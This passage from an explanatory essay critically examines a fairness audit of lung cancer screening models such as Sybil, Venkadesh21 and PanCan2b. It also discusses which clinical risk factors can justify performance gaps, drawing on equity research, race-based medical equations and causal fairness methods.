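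In the second stage, they looked for clinical factors that might explain the gaps. For each gap they examined, they took the ten factors whose frequency differed most between the two groups. They split the scans by one factor at a time, for example into scans of people with and without emphysema, and compared the groups again within each subset. If the gap persisted in either subset, they concluded that the factor did not explain it. If the gap shrank and was no longer significant in both subsets, they considered the factor a potential confounder.

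Following JustEFAB, Gaur and colleagues accepted a potential confounder as justification for a performance gap only if it was related to lung cancer risk and its link with the group came from biology, not from biased selection of participants. They classed a gap as unfair if no acceptable factor explained it.

### Men, women and height

Sybil ranked women's scans more accurately than men's, with an AUROC of 0.88 versus 0.81. At the threshold where it cleared 90% of cancer-free scans, it detected 66% of the cancers in women and 53% of those in men. At the threshold where it detected 90% of cancers, it cleared 56% of the cancer-free scans from women and 46% of those from men. Men supplied 59% of the training data, so a shortage of men can't explain the gap. Prevalence can't explain it either, since about 10% of the test scans from each sex came from people with cancer.

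The men had smoked more, with a median of 55 pack-years compared with 46 for the women. They were also more likely to have worked without a mask in jobs that are hazardous to the lungs (34% against 13%). Among people with that work history, Sybil's AUROC was 0.79 for both sexes. Among everyone else, it was 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men, so under the study's rule, working without a mask did not explain the gap. Eight other factors also failed to explain it. The gap was widest among people who had once had pneumonia, with an AUROC of 0.86 for women and 0.68 for men.

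Height was the exception. In this sample, 76% of the men but only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches (173 cm). The AUROC was 0.84 for women and 0.80 for men among the taller participants, and 0.88 and 0.84 among the shorter ones. Neither difference was significant, so height met the rule for a potential confounder of the AUROC gap. Gaur and colleagues rejected it as a justification because there is no strong link between height and lung cancer risk. A doctor has no medical reason to expect or accept more errors in tall people. They therefore judged the gap unfair, even though height seemed to explain part of it.

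It is not clear that height explains much. The AUROC gap fell from seven points to four in both the shorter and taller halves, but only ten scans with cancer came from taller women, so the confidence interval for their AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.96. Height also failed the rule for specificity, because at the 90% sensitivity threshold Sybil cleared 57% of cancer-free scans from shorter women and 49% of those from shorter men, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

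Sybil's developers had shown that the model can predict a person's sex, height and weight from a scan, and Gaur and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut. Venkadesh21, which analyzes only nodules, had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes on the same scans. This suggests that the cause lies in how Sybil uses the rest of the scan, but differences between the male and female patients could still be responsible. For instance, if men had more old scars elsewhere in their lungs, the scars could cause errors in a model that analyzes the whole scan without affecting one that analyzes only nodules.

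### Black and White participants

At the threshold that correctly classified 90% of cancer-free scans, Venkadesh21 detected 69% of the cancers in White participants and 39% of those in Black participants. The 39% rate is based on only 28 scans with cancer, of which the model detected 11 and missed 17.

None of the ten factors removed this gap. Hypertension (high blood pressure) was one of them, because 54% of the scans from Black participants and 33% of those from White participants came from people with that diagnosis:

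| | White: scans with cancer | White: sensitivity | Black: scans with cancer | Black: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 196 | 65% | 16 | 19% |
| No hypertension | 329 | 71% | 12 | 67% |
| All | 530 | 69% | 28 | 39% |

The gap was 46 points among people with hypertension and 4 points among people without it. Because the gap persisted in one of these groups, Gaur and colleagues concluded that hypertension did not explain it. They judged the gap unfair and thought the likely cause was a lack of training data. Black participants supplied 56 of the 1,199 scans with cancer in Venkadesh21's training set.

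The figures for Black participants are uncertain because the sample is small. The 19% represents 3 detections in 16 scans, and two more would have raised it to 31%. The same uncertainty appears in the results of Kitagawa's method, where the difference in hypertension accounts for about 1 of the 30 points using White participants' detection rates as the baseline, but about 10 using Black participants' rates.

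The gap as a whole is harder to explain by chance. A standard test comparing 11 detections out of 28 with 69% of 530 gives a *p*-value of about 0.002. However, the study compared sensitivities 63 times, across seven pairs of groups, three models and three thresholds. If there were no real gaps, the probability of at least one *p*-value that low could be as high as 13%.

The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 6%, Venkadesh21 detected 75% of the cancers in Black participants and 89% in White participants. At the threshold that detected 90% of cancers overall, it detected 82% and 90%. Black participants without cancer had slightly fewer false alarms at all three thresholds. A model that gives one group lower scores overall would produce this pattern. The same pattern appeared in the chest X-ray models that used a shared threshold.

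The conclusion that the gap is unfair holds only if the ten factors include everything clinically relevant. They covered smoking, other illnesses, farm work, height and sex, but none described the nodule, which is all that Venkadesh21 analyzes. Gaur and colleagues checked separately whether nodule size and type differed between Black and White participants, but had too few scans from Black participants to tell. If cancers in Black participants more often began as small or faint nodules, the gap would have a clinical explanation that the study could not have found.

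### Low body weight and emphysema

All three models produced false alarms more often for people with a body mass index below 25 than for heavier people. With its threshold set to detect 90% of cancers, Sybil correctly classified 46% of cancer-free scans from the lighter group and 53% from the heavier group. Its AUROC was 0.81 for the lighter group and 0.86 for the heavier group, a difference of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05).

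Emphysema was visible in 47% of the scans from lighter people and 32% of those from heavier people. Sybil performed worse on scans with emphysema, so this difference could make it perform worse for lighter people. Among people with emphysema, the AUROC was 0.78 for the lighter group and 0.81 for the heavier group. Among people without it, the AUROC was 0.84 for the lighter group and 0.88 for the heavier group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Gaur and colleagues concluded that emphysema may have confounded the performance gap. They also wrote that the bias may be "less ethically significant" because lighter participants had more lung cancer.

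Based on the published counts, emphysema seems to explain only a small part of the extra false alarms among lighter people. At the same threshold, Sybil raised a false alarm for 60% of lighter people with emphysema and 56% of heavier people with it. Among people without emphysema, the rates were 49% for lighter people and 44% for heavier people. By Kitagawa's method, the difference in how common emphysema is in the two groups accounts for about 2 points of the 7-point gap in their false alarm rates. The other 5 points come from lighter people having higher rates than heavier people with the same emphysema status.

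PanCan2b had a larger AUROC gap, at 0.73 for lighter people and 0.81 for heavier people. The model takes emphysema into account, but the gap widened among people with emphysema, to 0.68 against 0.80, so emphysema did not explain it.

### People without a diploma

The last gap is between people who had finished high school and those who had not. At the threshold that detected 90% of cancers, all three models correctly cleared a smaller share of cancer-free scans from people without a diploma than from people with one: 36% versus 45% for PanCan2b, 36% versus 51% for Sybil, and 55% versus 67% for Venkadesh21.

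Gaur and colleagues reached different verdicts for different models. Sybil's and Venkadesh21's gaps persisted whichever factor they held constant, so they classed both as unfair. They judged PanCan2b's gap fair because it seemed to disappear when they split the scans by age or by nodule diameter, both of which are established risk factors and inputs to the model. PanCan2b's specificity in each half was as follows:

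| | No diploma | Diploma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 61 | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| 61 or younger | 42% | 52% | 10 points |
| Nodule over 6 mm | 11% | 15% | 4 points |
| Nodule of 6 mm or less | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| All | 36% | 45% | 9 points |

Nodule diameter clearly matters, because the gap was much smaller among people whose nodules were in the same size range. When the sample was split by age, the gap was barely smaller among older people than in the whole sample, and no smaller among younger people. Age therefore did not meet the rule, which required the gap to shrink in both halves. Gaur and colleagues still counted age as a confounder because the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

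Kitagawa's method gives a clearer picture of how much each factor contributed. The published rates are rounded, so each figure may be off by about a point:

| | Gap in false positive rate | Part due to age | Part due to nodule diameter | Verdict of Gaur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanCan2b | 9 points | 2 | 7 | Fair |
| Sybil | 15 points | 1 to 2 | 3 | Unfair |
| Venkadesh21 | 12 points | 0 | 3 | Unfair |

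The calculation supports the contrast between PanCan2b and the other two models, but only because of nodule diameter. It also shows that a yes-or-no rule misses partial explanations. Nodule diameter accounts for about a quarter of Venkadesh21's gap, but it counts the same under the rule as a factor that accounts for none of it.

The method of choosing factors could easily have missed nodule diameter, the most important one. Gaur and colleagues ranked factors only by how much they differed between the groups, not by how much they affected the error rate. The age at which people started smoking ranked first. People who had started by 16 accounted for 80% of the scans from people without a diploma and 54% of the others, but starting age explains none of PanCan2b's gap. Nodule diameter ranked ninth out of ten because the share of scans with a large nodule differed by less than nine percentage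 points between the groups. Yet PanCan2b raised a false alarm for about 85% of cancer-free people with a large nodule and 10% of those with a small one.

### Gaps that received no test

Gaur and colleagues did not check two large gaps for confounders in the second stage. The first was between older and younger people, which they excluded because age is an established risk factor for lung cancer. At the threshold that detected 90% of cancers, Sybil cleared 45% of cancer-free scans from people over 61 and 57% of those from younger people. PanCan2b cleared 39% and 51%, and Venkadesh21 cleared 64% and 70%.

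This exemption assumes that higher risk justifies any number of extra false alarms. About 11% of the older group's scans came from people with cancer, compared with 8% of the younger group's. But a model could still exaggerate the effect of age. Gaur and colleagues could have tested this by checking calibration in each age group. If a score of 6% corresponded to a 6% risk in younger people but a 4% risk in older people, some of the older group's false alarms would occur because the model overestimated their risk.

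The second gap was between women and men in PanCan2b, which cleared 37% of cancer-free scans from women and 50% of those from men. This 13-point gap was larger than the one the study examined between people with and without a diploma. Gaur and colleagues suggest that it may come from the model's weight for sex, 0.6011, which makes a woman's predicted odds of cancer about 1.8 times those of an otherwise identical man. Cancer was equally common in women and men in these scans, which is a reason to check the weight. It does not prove the weight is wrong, because the women had smoked less.

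### When a gap loses its significance

The rule treats a gap as possibly explained if it is no longer significant. But splitting the scans makes each group smaller and its confidence interval wider, so a gap can lose significance without shrinking.

PanCan2b's results for people without a diploma illustrate this. In the whole sample, their gap was 9 points, and the intervals were narrow enough for any gap above about 6 to count. Among those over 61, the gap was 7 points but had to exceed about 8. The younger half had the largest gap, at 10 points, but it didn't count because the threshold was also about 10. The threshold was that high because only 103 cancer-free scans came from younger people without a diploma, which widened the intervals.

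Overlapping intervals are also a poor test of whether two groups differ, because the extremes of both intervals are unlikely to occur together. A direct test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for the older half and about 0.05 for the younger half. Combining the two halves, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a remaining gap of 8 points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 13). Most of the gap therefore seems to remain after holding age constant. The interval would be somewhat wider if it accounted for participants who supplied more than one scan.

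Small samples can hide gaps in the first stage too. At the threshold that cleared 90% of cancer-free scans, Sybil detected 43% of the cancers in Black participants and 59% of those in White participants. The intervals overlapped, and Gaur and colleagues reported no racial disparity for Sybil. But only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, so a gap had to exceed about 24 points to count as a disparity. The 16-point difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that Sybil works equally well for both groups.

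### Testing for equality

An equivalence test is designed to show that two groups are alike. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap, and researchers reject that assumption only if the data make it implausible. With few patients, they will usually fail to reject it even if it is false. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin that matters to patients, so whoever claims that the gap has gone must supply the evidence. Researchers choose the margin in advance, then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. They can conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, which is harder to achieve with a small sample.

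Among people with nodules in the same size range, PanCan2b's remaining gap between people with and without a diploma is about 3 percentage points, with a 90% interval from roughly 1 to 6. With a margin of 5 points, the gap just fails the test because the interval extends past the margin. The gap may well be small enough to ignore, but the data don't establish that. With a margin of 10 points, the gap would pass after holding nodule diameter constant but fail after holding age constant, where the interval reaches about 12.

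Choosing a margin is partly a moral decision. Five extra false alarms per 100 people may be tolerable if each leads only to another scan, but five extra missed cancers per 100 are much harder to accept. The margin for sensitivity should therefore probably be narrower, although sensitivity is the measure with the least data.

No equivalence test could have succeeded for Venkadesh21's racial gap. Even if the model had detected exactly 69% of cancers in both groups, the 90% interval for the difference would have extended about 15 points in each direction. To have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal groups differ by less than 10 points, the study would have needed about 280 scans with cancer from Black participants, ten times as many as it had.

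### Holding several factors constant

People without a diploma were older, had larger nodules and had smoked for longer. If each of these differences adds a few points to a gap, a researcher who controls for one factor at a time may find that no single factor explains the gap, even if all of them together do.

The verdict that age and nodule diameter explain PanCan2b's gap could be correct, although neither comparison on its own shows this. Age accounts for about 2 of the 9 points and diameter for about 7. If the two were unrelated, holding both constant would remove nearly the whole gap. If older people tend to have larger nodules, their contributions overlap and more of the gap would remain.

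Sybil's gap is less likely to disappear. Nodule diameter accounts for about 3 of its 15 points, and age, years of smoking and work without a mask each account for 1 or 2. Even if these four factors didn't overlap, they would explain only about half of the gap, and they certainly do overlap, since older people have had more years to smoke. However, nodules were split only at 6 mm, and a finer division might explain more.

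Regression can hold several factors constant without dividing the patients into ever smaller groups. For false alarms, a researcher could use only the cancer-free scans and fit the model

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × diameter + *b*₄ × years of smoking + …

where *p* is the probability of a false alarm and *G* is 1 for people without a diploma and 0 for everyone else. If *b*₁ is zero, people with the same age, nodule diameter and smoking history have the same chance of a false alarm whatever their education. The researcher can convert *b*₁ and its confidence interval into percentage points and then apply an equivalence test.

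Regression assumes that each factor affects the odds in the way the formula describes, and it can produce an estimate that looks precise even for kinds of patients who are almost absent from one group. It also needs enough errors to estimate each factor's effect. Gaur and colleagues write that splitting by several risk factors at once would have left too few scans with cancer for some comparisons, such as those by race. That is a good reason not to adjust the 28 scans from Black participants for ten factors together, but it applies much less to false alarms among people without a diploma, who supplied 360 cancer-free scans.

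### Other evaluations of Sybil

As Gaur and colleagues acknowledge, earlier evaluations found no difference between the sexes in Sybil's one-year AUROC, either on another set of NLST scans or at American hospitals. On 10,573 screening scans from two Boston hospitals, the one-year AUROC was 0.89 for both women and men, but the six-year AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.79 for men, close to the gap Gaur and colleagues found.

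A difference in labels might explain this. Sybil's one-year score estimates the chance of a diagnosis within a year of the scan. Gaur and colleagues counted a scan as cancerous if the participant received a lung cancer diagnosis, with no one-year limit. Their test may therefore have included cancers diagnosed more than a year after the scan, which Sybil seems to predict better in women. If so, part of the gap would reflect long-term prediction rather than the detection of cancers already present.

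The evidence on race conflicts even within one hospital system, run by the University of Illinois in Chicago. Zakkar, Perwaiz and colleagues combined Sybil's score with seven clinical characteristics in *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations*. Depending on how many years ahead it predicted, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91 in NLST but only 0.63 to 0.72 among Black participants in Chicago. After the researchers retrained it with some of the Chicago patients, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.87 on other patients from the same system. Unlike Gaur and colleagues, they adjusted their *p*-values for the number of comparisons.

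In *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, Behrman (2025) describes a more favourable result from the same system's screening programme. Mary Pasquinelli, the programme's director, and her colleagues tested Sybil on the first scans of 2,092 people, 62% of whom were Black. The AUROC was 0.94 at one year and 0.79 at six years. The results reportedly "remained strong" among Black participants, but Behrman gives no separate figures for this group.

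The two teams chose their patients differently, which may be why they disagree. Pasquinelli's team used first scans from people enrolled in screening. Zakkar's team searched medical records for people with a history of smoking, included repeat scans, and identified cancers from diagnosis codes.

In CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction*, Pasquinelli says the data suggest that Sybil is "race- and ethnicity-agnostic". Good performance in a mostly Black population is valuable evidence that the model is useful there, but showing that it works equally well across groups requires comparing them. Only 68 people in the study had lung cancer, and 16% of the participants were White. If cancer was equally common in every group, about 11 of the 68 were White, too few to rule out a large performance gap in either direction.

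Comparing AUROCs from separate studies doesn't solve this problem, because Sybil's performance depends heavily on who is in the sample. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a one-year AUROC of only 0.67 among hospital patients. Many had a different type of scan from those Sybil was built for, but excluding those patients raised the AUROC only to 0.68. A more likely reason is that all the patients had persistent nodules, which made those with cancer harder to tell apart from the rest.

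Most newer models have had even less scrutiny. According to AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026), a review of 91 new models for lung cancer screening and lung nodules found that few had been tested on outside data or checked for calibration.

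## Which risk factors may justify a gap

Gaur and colleagues accepted nodule diameter as a justification for PanCan2b's extra false alarms among people without a diploma. They rejected height as a justification for Sybil's poorer ranking of men's scans, although height seemed to explain part of that gap. The verdicts differ because of the argument's second premise, that the factor is clinically valid. "Clinically valid" has several meanings, and not all of them help show that a gap is fair.

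### Predictors, causes and reasons

A risk factor may be clinically valid because it predicts a disease, because it causes the disease, or because it is a proper reason for a medical decision. For lung cancer, smoking is valid in all three ways. A large lung nodule predicts lung cancer and is a proper reason for a follow-up scan, but it doesn't cause the cancer and may already be the cancer. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes lung cancer, but it can't help a doctor predict the disease in a patient whose home nobody has tested.

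Schooling also predicts lung cancer. PLCOm2012, a model that some screening programmes use to decide whom to invite, assigns a higher risk to people with less schooling than to others who have smoked just as much. Having less schooling doesn't itself damage the lungs, but it probably stands in for exposures that the model doesn't include, such as dust at work or other people's smoke. Whether schooling should influence a decision depends on the decision. Inviting people with little schooling to screening slightly earlier seems harmless, but few doctors would use schooling to decide which patients to operate on.

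Medical records can show that a factor predicts a disease, but showing that it causes the disease takes experiments or careful comparisons that rule out other explanations. Neither kind of evidence can establish that the factor is a proper reason for a decision, because that is partly an ethical judgement. A factor must be valid in this third sense to justify a gap, since the argument's moral premise is about treating patients according to their needs. If prediction were enough, a hospital could defend almost any gap, because income, postcode and insurance also predict disease.

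### Jackson's criteria

*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) discusses how researchers should decide which factors are allowable. The main example is high blood pressure in the United States, which remains uncontrolled more often in black patients than in white patients. Researchers usually adjust for age and sex when studying differences in health, and for clinical need when studying differences in care, as in the Institute of Medicine's definition. Jackson describes three considerations that can change these defaults.

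The first consideration is whether anyone can modify the factor or respond to its effects. Nobody can change a patient's age or genes, so some people hold that differences arising from them are not unfair. Jackson notes the objection that society can still respond to the effects of such factors, for example by developing cancer drugs for particular genetic profiles. If society could respond but doesn't, the resulting difference may be part of the disparity.

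Jackson considers it reasonable not to adjust for pre-existing conditions when comparing patients' outcomes. Black patients more often lack health insurance and face other barriers to care, so they arrive at the clinic with more chronic illness. The clinic can't undo a patient's diabetes, but it can adapt the treatment or consult a specialist. Adjusting for diabetes would therefore remove from the measured disparity any harm caused by treating diabetic patients badly.

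Age is different in this example because it lowers the disadvantaged group's risk. Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people. Suppose blood pressure stays high in 30% of black and 20% of white patients under 60, and in 50% of black and 40% of white patients who are older. If 70% of the black patients but only 30% of the white patients are under 60, the overall rates are 36% and 34%. The gap is ten percentage points within each age group, but only two without adjustment for age.

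Jackson thus advises leaving an innate factor unadjusted mainly when the disadvantaged group is worse off on it, and adjusting for it when that group is better off. The advice is deliberately lopsided, which suits researchers looking for hidden disadvantage. But someone trying to find out whether a gap is fair could object that following it means assuming part of the answer.

The second consideration is what Jackson calls the social contract, which applies to goods such as treatment. Society has norms about who should receive these goods, and the criteria in those norms are allowable. A decision to intensify blood pressure treatment should depend on age, sex, current blood pressure and diabetes, but not socioeconomic status. Diabetes can therefore be allowable when comparing treatment decisions but not when comparing health outcomes, even among the same patients.

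*Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of such a decision. Doctors intensify treatment 8 percentage points more often for black patients than for white patients, but the difference vanishes among patients whose blood pressure is equally well controlled. The extra treatment is a response to need, and an analyst who ignored blood pressure would misinterpret it.

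Even accepted criteria are sometimes open to question. Organ transplant committees often consider how much support a patient will have from family and friends when deciding who joins the waiting list. If black patients join the list less often partly for this reason, researchers may want to treat social support as part of the disparity and not adjust for it.

The third consideration is the purpose of the measurement. If an agency ranked clinics by their racial gaps in blood pressure control without adjusting for other illnesses, clinics with many very ill patients would score badly and might start to avoid them. Jackson thinks adjusting for pre-existing conditions may be right for that use after all.

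*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) treats only age and sex as allowable. Jackson, Hsu and colleagues similarly adjusted for age and gender, but not socioeconomic status, in a trial at 30 primary care practices. After two years, the rate of uncontrolled blood pressure was about 17 percentage points higher among black patients than white patients under each of the two improvement programmes.

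Fu, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Outcomes Among Black and White Patients With Cancer*, adjusted for a much longer list of factors, including smoking, obesity, diabetes and kidney disease. They cited the Institute of Medicine's definition, which is about care, but their main outcome was how ill the patients became. Diabetes affected 38% of the black patients and 24% of the white patients, so Jackson's reasoning about pre-existing conditions would count against adjusting for it. Black patients still had worse outcomes after the adjustment, so the long list doesn't weaken that finding. If the gap had disappeared, the conclusion would have depended heavily on which factors were on the list.

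### Hard cases in lung cancer screening

Jackson writes about health and health care, not about prediction model errors. A false alarm has something in common with both health care and health, because it leads to a medical decision, to recommend another scan, and it harms the patient.

The two perspectives lead to different conclusions about age. A doctor may properly consider age when deciding who needs a scan, so it is allowable under the social contract. But if a false alarm is a harm, age is not allowable under Jackson's reasoning about innate factors, because people without a diploma are older than graduates and so are at a disadvantage. Developers can build models that make fewer errors in older people. Venkadesh21 raised far fewer false alarms for older people than PanCan2b did, which means that many of PanCan2b's false alarms come from the limits of the model, not from age itself.

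Nodule size is a stronger justification for a gap because it is direct evidence about the disease. Almost any doctor would follow up a large nodule more closely, whoever the patient was. But doctors also look at a nodule's shape, density and growth. If these show that a large nodule is harmless, its size is a weak justification for a false alarm.

Emphysema raises the risk of lung cancer, so it is also a valid reason for caution. A model could make errors in people with emphysema because it gives them higher scores to reflect their higher risk, or because it misclassifies damaged tissue as a tumour. Comparing people with the same emphysema status would shrink the gap in either case, even though only the first explanation reflects clinical need. Checking calibration among people with emphysema would help distinguish the two explanations.

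Smoking may be a fair source of difference because it damages the lungs whether or not the smoker is to blame, so a doctor has to take it into account. This justifies only the part of a gap that the extra risk accounts for. Some people might accept the difference because they see smoking as a choice, but that is a weak reason, since many smokers become addicted in adolescence.

Body mass index is harder to classify. Thin people have a higher risk of lung cancer in many studies, but this may be partly because smoking reduces weight and because undiagnosed cancer can cause weight loss. A single measurement can't distinguish unexplained weight loss, a warning sign that any doctor would act on, from lifelong thinness, which isn't a warning sign. Body mass index is therefore useful for predicting lung cancer, but it is doubtful that it justifies a performance gap.

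Accepting education as a valid risk factor because it predicts cancer creates a logical problem as well as a moral one. Researchers can't hold education constant to study a gap between people with different levels of education, because everyone with the same level is in the same group, leaving no one to compare. The same problem arises when a model uses race as a predictor and the gap is between racial groups.

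### Race in kidney and lung equations

Doctors have used race as a predictor for decades. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. An equation published in 2009 and widely used in the United States multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was black. In the developers' data, black people had better kidney function on average than other people of the same age, sex and creatinine level. Race was therefore a statistically valid predictor, but nobody had established a biological cause. A common explanation, that black people have more muscle, had little support.

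US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 units. A non-black patient with an estimate of 18 would have qualified, but the multiplier raised a black patient's estimate from 18 to almost 21, so the black patient had to wait.

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and later told hospitals to correct the waiting times of black patients whom the old equations had delayed. When Inker and colleagues compared the equations, the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in black people and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The performance gap between the groups grew,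 but the errors now tend to bring black patients earlier treatment instead of delaying it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the gap.

Lung function tests compare how much air a person can blow out with what is normal for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories also adjusted for race, typically setting the normal value for black people 10 to 15% lower. If pollution, poverty or childhood illness caused some of that difference, the adjustment made damaged lungs look healthy. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that don't use race. These equations classify more black people as having impaired lungs. That can help them get treatment or disability benefits, but it can also make surgeons less likely to consider them fit for a lung cancer operation.

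### When injustice causes the risk

Even well-established risk factors can result from injustice. An employer who doesn't supply masks exposes workers to dust, and a patient who can't afford a doctor lives with an untreated illness. Gaur and colleagues required the link between a factor and a group to come from biology rather than biased selection of participants. When a group has a higher cancer risk because of workplace dust, the link comes from neither. The same may be true of the link between schooling and nodule size, since leaving school early doesn't make nodules grow.

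The most serious moral objection to the argument is that its third premise contrasts need with identity, but an unjust society can make people's needs depend on their identity. If people without a diploma have more false alarms because they had to take dustier jobs, the gap reflects both need and identity.

A defender of the argument can reply that a model has to flag patients who need care, whatever caused the need. In the earlier example of a model that flagged every large nodule, group B had 500 large nodules and 450 false alarms, compared with 200 and 180 in group A. Suppose group B's extra nodules come from unsafe work. Without better information, a hospital could reduce group B's false alarms to 180 only by ignoring 300 of that group's large nodules. Since one in ten large nodules was cancer, the hospital would miss 30 more cancers in people who had already suffered an injustice.

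In the best-known account of the other side, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2023) argues that decisions based on accurate data can compound an earlier injustice if that injustice produced the differences in the data. Making the data more accurate doesn't help in such cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes one of Hellman's examples, in which a lender turns down a woman because her income is low, and it is low because her employer pays women less. The lender's information is correct, but the refusal adds to the harm. Hellman's concern is that past injustice may limit how people today can treat its victims. The 2020 draft of the paper distinguishes this from two other possible duties, to compensate victims and to build fairer institutions.

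The woman loses the loan because of her low income, but in lung screening a worker's higher risk brings extra scans, which may save the worker's life. Hellman's argument is therefore a poor reason to leave the exposure out of the model. It is stronger against false alarms, because they subject healthy workers to extra radiation, anxiety and sometimes surgery on top of the exposure itself. Some philosophers doubt that acting on an accurate prediction wrongs the individual in this way, and are more concerned that such decisions maintain existing inequalities. On their view, it would matter whether false alarms cost low-paid workers wages or discouraged them from being screened.

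Both sides can be right, because a factor can be worth using even if its effects are unfair. The hospital should follow up the workers' nodules. Dust explains the workers' extra false alarms, but that doesn't make the burden fair.

Asthma and reported drug use, two examples from JustEFAB, call for different responses. Children who grow up with damp housing and traffic fumes are more likely to have asthma, and many of them come from poor or minority families. Although the cause may be unjust, these children are really ill, and a model that lowered their scores to match those of other children would deprive them of treatment. But reports of drug use may reflect how doctors treat people rather than what those people need. In 1990, Chasnoff, Landress and Barrett reported that black and white pregnant women in a Florida county had tested positive for alcohol or illegal drugs at similar rates,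 but that black women were about ten times as likely to be reported to the authorities. A model that learned from such reports would give black women higher scores even though their need was no greater.

Many factors fall between these examples. When injustice leaves an infection untreated, the infection can cause harmless lung nodules, which may lead to many false alarms but add little risk of cancer. In that case, patients face more errors with little added need for screening, so the defense of the gap is much weaker.

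### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

One factor can thus affect a decision in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. Some researchers try to separate these with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, along a route that is not allowed. An employer may hire more men than women because more men have a skill that the job requires, but may not consider gender itself. Whether a route is allowed can depend on the job. A fitness test that more men pass may be acceptable in construction but not in accounting.

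The definition uses a hypothetical combination of two groups. Let *D*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) be the decision for a person who belongs to group *a* but whose value of the factor *M* is what it would have been in group *a*′. The total effect of group membership then has two parts:

- Direct effect: *E*[*D*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))] − *E*[*D*(*a*′)]
- Indirect effect through *M*: *E*[*D*(*a*)] − *E*[*D*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))]

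In the earlier example with a 15.5-point gap, the direct effect would be 2 points and the indirect effect through nodule size would be 13.5 points. These are the same values as in the statistical division with group B's rates as the baseline. The causal version adds the claim that group membership produces these differences.

With more factors, researchers can divide the effect further. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, use the example of university admissions. Race may affect a student's educational opportunities, which affect the student's academic preparation and practice for the entrance test. An admissions committee might consider the route through preparation fair but the one through test practice unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. It defines a decision as fair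 to a person if the decision would have been the same had the person's sensitive characteristic been different along the unfair routes only.

*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to models for four diseases. In the records of patients with heart disease, having a typical man's medical history instead of a typical woman's raised the rate of heart attack diagnoses by 0.8 percentage points, but raised the rate of predicted heart attacks by 15.3 points. Kashyap and colleagues concluded that the model was tuned to the symptoms typical of men. Some of the increase may simply come from the model's threshold. A threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity can flag many more patients than have the disease, which leaves room for larger differences in predictions than in diagnoses.

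Leaving race and gender out of the model hardly changed the effect. Discarding the features that differed most between men and women cut it to 2.7 points, but lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.70. The method also can't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable parts of a medical history, because it treats the whole history as a single route. A real difference in symptoms and a diagnosis that a doctor missed would both count towards the same 15.3 points.

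### What the causal approach assumes

Researchers can calculate these effects only if their diagram is correct and they have measured every important common cause of the factors in it. Even these conditions may not be enough, and *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that is likely to be common in health data. Schooling affects income, and income may affect both how much people smoke and which hospital scans them. If the route through smoking is acceptable and the route through choice of hospital is not, data on all of these factors can't separate the two effects without further assumptions, because both routes pass through income.

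Their own method selects or reweights people so that the groups have the same distribution of allowable factors, then compares the results. This doesn't require a causal diagram, but it doesn't show which route produced the remaining difference. The method resembles the conditioning that Gaur and colleagues used, but makes explicit the moral choice of which factors to allow.

The causal approach also requires a clear definition of what it means to change someone's group. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that this is especially difficult to define for race. Researchers who study hiring can sometimes change the name on an application and observe how employers react, but a CT scan has no similar detail to change. Changing a patient's schooling is easier to imagine, although the effect would depend on when and how it changed.

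Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, provide a warning about direct effects. They analysed deaths among about a million intensive care patients in Australia and 39,000 in Boston:

| Difference in death rate (majority minus minority) | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Through age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
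| Through chronic illness, diagnosis and severity | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Direct effect | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Total | −0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Plečko and colleagues think that poor access to primary care explains the direct effect, in which belonging to a minority seems to protect patients. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, probably in many cases with conditions that earlier treatment could have prevented. Such patients may be less ill than others in intensive care, in ways the records don't capture, and so more likely to survive. The direct effect includes this difference, along with everything else the diagram leaves out. A model that used minority status to predict survival might be accurate, but it would treat a result of poor access to care as a sign of good health.

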